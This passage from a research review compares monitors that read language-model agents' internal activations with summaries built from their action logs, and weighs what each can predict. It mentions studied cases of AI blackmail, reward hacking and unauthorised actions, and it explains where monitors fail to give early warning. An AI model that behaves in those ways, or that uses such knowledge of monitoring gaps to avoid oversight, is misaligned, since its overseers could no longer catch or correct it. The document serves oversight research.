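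Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of unsafe texts, before the model continued them. The probes identified the texts' subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUC of 0.801, which is clearly better than chance, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

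Kaur and colleagues also read the last token of each step, and their labels measure how promising the situation is. Their probes could succeed by recognising that the agent is in a hopeless position, without detecting what it will do next. This objection applies less to GAVEL, which aims to recognise what is happening in a conversation. But several of GAVEL's elements are topics, and the same objection would apply if someone used it to forecast an agent's actions.

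The third test used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotions. But in two runs with the same beginning, the model's states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as they must be in a transformer, because the same text produces the same activations. Similarly, no unit in the maze agent can indicate the turn before the cue appears. A monitor therefore can't give early warning of a decision that depends on information still to come.

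Steering the model along the emotion directions affected its behaviour, but tests with unrelated directions, such as those for cats, weather, sports and geography, weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotions. The same concern applies to *Breaking Bad* (2026), which describes an internal state that precedes reward hacking and uses steering to show that it plays a causal role. It also applies to Kaur and colleagues and to Wilhelm and Kao, who compared steered agents with unsteered ones. A comparison with unrelated directions would show whether their effects depend on "success" or "hacking" in particular.

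Fomin and colleagues describe their negative results as limited to the cases they tested. In contrast, *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that internal states predicted a different kind of behaviour, unauthorised actions, early enough to block them. This disagreement makes it especially important to test a monitor in new situations and to compare it with one that reads only the text. If the text alone predicts the action equally well, the activations add nothing to the forecast.

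### The whole chain is still missing

A brief literature search found no system that turns a language-model agent's activations into levels and edges, combines them into temporal formulas and checks the formulas on new runs. The search was too limited to rule one out. The studies above each supply some of the links:

| Study | Levels | Edges or trends | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenfeld and colleagues | 23 named elements | none | none |
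| Kaur and colleagues | success or failure at each step | none | none |
| Wilhelm and Kao | a score, without fixed levels | late change and slope within a step | none |
| Rogers and colleagues | alarm thresholds | lasting rises | none |

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) decodes richer symbols from a model's activations, in the form of statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), but these statements contain no information about time.

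Work on language-model agents has not yet applied temporal logic to activation symbols. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what these agents should do. But in systems such as *ProbGuard* (2025) and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), the symbols come from an agent's recorded behaviour or observations, not its activations.

Formulas written for a recurrent network would also need to change for a transformer. "The cue signal stays high from step 3 to step 10" is a reasonable test of memory in the original maze agent, but the agent in the text version can fail it and still turn the right way. A formula about order, such as "the cue signal rises at the cue and again before the turn", would suit a transformer better. Tasks with a known state would be good for testing such formulas. One example is the six-state login page in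 *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, where a wrong symbol leads to a wrong prediction about which actions are allowed.

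## Summaries made from actions instead of activations

Researchers can also build temporal formulas and state machines from a log of what an agent observes and does, without recording activations. A log is easy to collect and doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an activation-based summary has to be better than one made from a log to justify the extra work.

In the maze, a summary made from the log is already a strong alternative to one made from activations. The log records a left cue at step 3 and a left turn at step 10, so "after a left cue, the agent turns left at the junction" is a checkable rule that predicts the turn seven steps ahead. The rule about m and j can't predict anything until j goes high near the junction.

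### Formulas that describe a strategy

An early example from 2022 is *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, which describes how agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The researchers converted each battle into yes-or-no features, such as "an enemy is close", and grouped similar battles. They then searched each group for formulas that fit templates such as

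F(C ∧ X(G[0,d] A))

This means that condition C holds at some point and the agent then keeps doing action A for a set time. A single lapse would make a strict "always" false, so they required A on only a certain fraction of the steps.

A formula scores well if it is true much more often of the agent than of a second agent that acts at random, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a formula is true in 90% of the agent's battles and 50% of the random agent's, it scores 0.37. If the second figure is 85%, it scores only 0.01. The researchers also applied the method to a hand-written expert with known rules, such as attacking the enemy's command centre directly if it is undefended and the middle lane is open. They could check the formulas against those rules, whereas a trained network has no known rules to check against.

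Acting differently from a random agent is an easy test to pass, however. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) use a similar comparison in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*. For each policy, their system, TLNet, learned to distinguish 500 runs of the trained robot from 500 random walks. TLNet learns formulas with two parts, a task that the robot completes at some point and a constraint that it respects throughout. The researchers supply the basic statements, such as "the robot is at the goal", and training weights each one and removes the least important.

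Its accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.99 on seven simulated policies. For a robot that has to reach a goal while another robot chases it, the most common formula was "eventually reach the goal, and never touch the chaser", which is the intended behaviour. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a true formula. When the task was to push a block to a target, a competing method returned "the block is always at the target", which can't be true because the robot has to move the block there first. The method still had an accuracy of 0.97.

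One likely reason is that "always" has a softer meaning in this version of the logic. Instead of the lowest robustness over all steps, TLNet and the competing method, as the researchers adapted it, use a weighted average that favours low values:

Σ r_t exp(−r_t/σ) / Σ exp(−r_t/σ)

where r_t is the robustness at step t and σ was 0.5 in the experiments. If r_t is 0.8 at nine steps and −0.2 at one, the minimum is −0.2 and the "always" statement is false. The average is about 0.35, so the same statement counts as true. Anyone who reads such a formula in plain English should therefore check it again with the strict definition.

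TLNet also gave nearly the same formula for two capture-the-flag policies with different rewards. One policy earned points for capturing the flag and eliminating its opponent, and the other only for capturing the flag. The most common formulas had the same statements, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 for the first policy and 0.31 and 0.69 for the second. The policies may behave alike, or the formulas may capture only what distinguishes both policies from a random walk. Training TLNet to distinguish the two policies from each other would help show which explanation is right.

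### State machines from agents' logs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) extracts state machines from the logs of language-model agents. The method reduces each message to one symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent calls, and arranges the sequences of symbols in a tree. It then merges all nodes reached by the same symbol, so the machine has one state per symbol plus a starting state.

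On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, and on the eight datasets of real runs with known outcomes, they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled. But each state records only the latest symbol. In the maze, the state at the junction would be the same after either cue, so the machine would allow both turns and could follow every run without being able to predict the direction. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their machines' next-step predictions match those of a table that counts which symbol follows which.

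The counts can still help predict what an agent will do. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the counts and common continuations and asked it to predict an agent's next step. On all eight datasets tested, it was more accurate than with Agent Workflow Memory, which lists typical workflows from successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. For customer-service tasks in retail, accuracy was 65.1% with the machine, 52.9% with the workflows and 27.6% with neither. The way the machine was described mattered a lot, since accuracy on the same tasks was slightly lower with three other descriptions than with the workflows.

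Cho and colleagues also predicted failures on nine datasets, using features such as how often an agent visits each state and how unusual its transitions are. The AUROC was as high as 0.94, and it was 0.80 for SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. In a like-for-like comparison on SWE-agent, the state features reached 0.813 and ordinary sequence features reached 0.793, so the state machine itself added little.

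A simpler monitor for SWE-agent raised its alarms after 32% of a run on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Because 84.3% of all runs failed, these figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run.

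In another test, one machine built from the customer-service runs of four language models could replay each model's runs perfectly. The researchers take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine's structure more than the model does. This is weak evidence, because a machine built from pooled runs can follow nearly all of them by construction. Stronger evidence is that machines built separately for each model shared most of their transitions. If the researchers are right, these machines mainly describe the system around the model, which limits what they can reveal about the network.

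### Letting a language model choose the symbols

Cho and colleagues' method needs a separate rule for extracting symbols from each dataset. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the symbols instead. The model reads an agent's runs, proposes categories for the actions and observations, merges categories that mean the same thing, and assigns every step to a pair of these categories. Alergia, the tree-merging algorithm that Hudák and colleagues also used, then learns a probabilistic state machine.

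Unlike merging by the latest symbol, Alergia's comparison of continuations can preserve the cue in the maze. In its standard form, at a 5% setting, it treats two frequencies as different if they differ by more than

1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs that pass through the two points. With eight left-cue runs and eight right-cue runs the limit is 0.96, so the algorithm can keep the cues apart if the agent always turns the right way. With seven of each the limit is 1.03, which no difference between frequencies can exceed. A log can therefore reveal a memory, but only if there are enough runs.

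Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tests the security of computers by trying to gain full control of them. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. On one machine, the agent asks which commands it may run, and the answer shows that it can take control immediately. In 30% of cases it does so at the next step. Otherwise, it explores further, for example by running a command that gives it no useful information. The researchers say they don't know exactly why. The learned model labels the answer "exploitable", but that label comes from the language model that chose the categories, so it doesn't show that the agent noticed the opportunity.

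To test whether the learned models are useful, the researchers used them to help a much smaller language model attack the same machines, with five runs on each:

| Help given to the small model | Successful runs out of 60 | Machines with at least one success, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Most common path | 1 | 1 |
| Short strategy | 5 | 1 |
| Longer guide | 5 | 1 |
| Dynamic mode | 17 | 4 |

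The dynamic mode made a clear difference, but results varied widely between machines. The small model succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on four machines and in none of the 40 runs on the other eight. With the short strategy or the longer guide, it succeeded every time on one machine and never on the others. The short strategy also drew on the commands the original agent had executed, so not all the help came from the learned model. These results measure usefulness, and a summary can be useful without high fidelity.

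### Testing whether a chain fits

Both methods produce a machine even when the log doesn't suit one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a method with tests that can reject its result. It clusters an agent's steps into states, counts the transitions between them, and adds two final states for success and failure. The resulting Markov chain gives the probability of success within any number of steps. For example, if an agent has a single working state and at every step succeeds with probability 0.10 and fails with probability 0.05, it has a 54% chance of succeeding within ten steps and a 67% chance of succeeding eventually.

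The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares the predicted times to success with the observed ones. The second checks whether a chain that uses the last two states fits better, after a penalty for its extra parameters. In 15 sets of simulated runs where the next state depended on the last two, the second test detected the problem every time and the first never did. The combined test also accepted all 30 sets of runs from a chain where the next state depended only on the current one.

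The researchers then fitted chains to 200 runs from each of seven simulated agent frameworks and tested them on 200 more. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. But these runs came from true Markov chains with added noise, so the result shows only that the method can recover such a chain. The researchers leave the question of whether real agents behave like Markov chains to future work.

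The two tests can also miss a longer memory. Suppose the maze agent sees the cue at the first step and then walks at least one step along a corridor, which ends with the same probability at each step. The chain predicts the timing of the turn correctly, and predicting from the last two states instead of one doesn't help because the cue is further back by the time the agent turns. The chain therefore passes both tests, even though it gives left and right turns equal probability after either cue. Comparing the runs separately for each cue would reveal the error.

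### Levels and trends in a controller's inputs

The symbols closest to those used for activations appear in work on mobile networks. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, explain agents that control tasks such as video streaming, some of which receive forecasts of network conditions. Their system describes each input by its latest change, its level and its forecast trend. In one example, throughput (the rate at which data arrives) rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second and the forecast falls to 9.7 over the next four steps. The symbol is

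inc(tput, High, Dropping)

Combining three kinds of change, five levels and three trends gives at most 45 symbols per input. The levels are percentiles of earlier values, so "High" does not necessarily mean that the agent's behaviour has changed. The same is true of quantile cuts on activations.

For each symbol, the system counts how often the agent took each action. An input's influence score is large if the actions that usually follow its current symbol differ from the average over all inputs and match what the agent just did. This can show, from the inputs alone, whether the agent reduced video quality because throughput was low or because it was high but about to drop.

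But the researchers calculate the score from counts, without changing an input to see whether the action changes. So, as with units m and n, two inputs could get the same score even if the network ignored one of them.

The symbols also helped find a possible design flaw in one streaming agent, which received four future values of bandwidth but only past and current values of throughput. Its actions were most strongly related to throughput from two steps earlier, which suggested that it was applying a pattern learned from one input to the other. After Jabbari and colleagues gave both inputs the same time format, the average bitrate advantage over an agent without forecasts rose from 1.8% to 9.0%. However, the new agent also received more forecasts, from a different forecasting model, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

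### What activations could add

The main argument for recording activations is that they may show a state before the agent acts on it. Suppose a pattern on the corridor wall disturbs the maze agent's memory. The activation of unit m falls at step 6, and the agent turns the wrong way at step 10. A monitor that reads m could warn of the error four steps early, while the rule "after a left cue, the agent turns left" would still predict a left turn.

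However, a log that includes everything the agent saw isn't missing any information in this example, because the complete inputs, any randomly chosen tokens and the weights determine every activation. The advantage of m is practical, because nobody knew that the wall pattern mattered, whereas the network had already processed it into a signal that is easy to read. The advantage is larger over a log that keeps only tool names, but a richer log might remove it. For language-model agents, the evidence that internal readings give early warning is mixed, partly because they often describe the situation more than the coming action.

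Activations might also show which of two possible causes led to an action. SIA shows that a log can sometimes do this too, if the causes appear separately in the inputs. If they always appear together, a researcher can vary them independently in an experiment, for example by giving the streaming agent a low throughput with a steady forecast. This requires control over the agent's inputs but no access to its activations.

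The security agent's unnecessary command is a harder case because the log looks the same whether the agent didn't notice that it could take control or noticed and wanted to confirm it. A probe for "I can take control now" might distinguish the two, but it might also respond to the text that reveals the opportunity, even if the agent hadn't understood it. To rule that out, a researcher would have to change the probed signal and see whether the agent skips the extra command.

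The third argument concerns what an agent doesn't write down. A researcher can find some of this from logs by repeating a run with one thing changed. For example, removing a planted hint shows whether the answer depended on it, even if the agent never mentioned it. But the researcher has to know what to remove. Also, nobody can rerun a deployed agent's past actions in the real world, whereas activations are available from the original run.

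Activation readings may also be the only record of a plan that the agent never had a chance to carry out. That is a strong reason to collect them, but such readings are also the hardest to verify because there is no action to compare them with. Wilhelm and Kao's reward-hacking score was highest for an agent that rarely cheated. Giving the agent a safe opportunity to carry out the supposed plan would provide better evidence than the reading alone.

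### Comparing both on the same runs

A fair comparison needs one set of runs with complete logs and activations. The researcher would use half of the runs to build the summaries and keep the other half for testing. At fixed points in each test run, four predictors would forecast the next action:

1. A state machine or set of formulas that uses symbols from the log.
2. One of the same kind and size that uses activation symbols.
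3. One that uses both.
4. A language model that reads the complete log.

If the third predictor does no better than the first, the activations add nothing to the forecast. If it beats the first but not the fourth, the activations supply details that are missing from the log's symbols but that a better reader can find in the log.

The most informative cases are pairs of runs with the same log symbols up to some step but different next actions. A predictor that uses only the log symbols has to make the same prediction for both runs. Suppose there are 200 independent pairs in which the agent turns left in one run and right in the other. Guessing which is which would give about 100 correct answers, and 115 or more only about 2% of the time. A higher score for the activation symbols would show that they contain useful information that the log symbols lack. If the agent chooses its actions partly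 at random, some pairs will differ only by luck. Restarting the agent several times from the same point would show how much of the difference is predictable.

To test faithfulness, which prediction alone can't do, the researcher would restart a run from a saved point and change only the signal that the activation summary names. The log up to that point would be identical, so the prediction from a log-based summary wouldn't change. If the action changed as the activation summary predicts, and equally large changes to other signals had no such effect, this would be evidence, which a log can't provide, that the network uses the signal.
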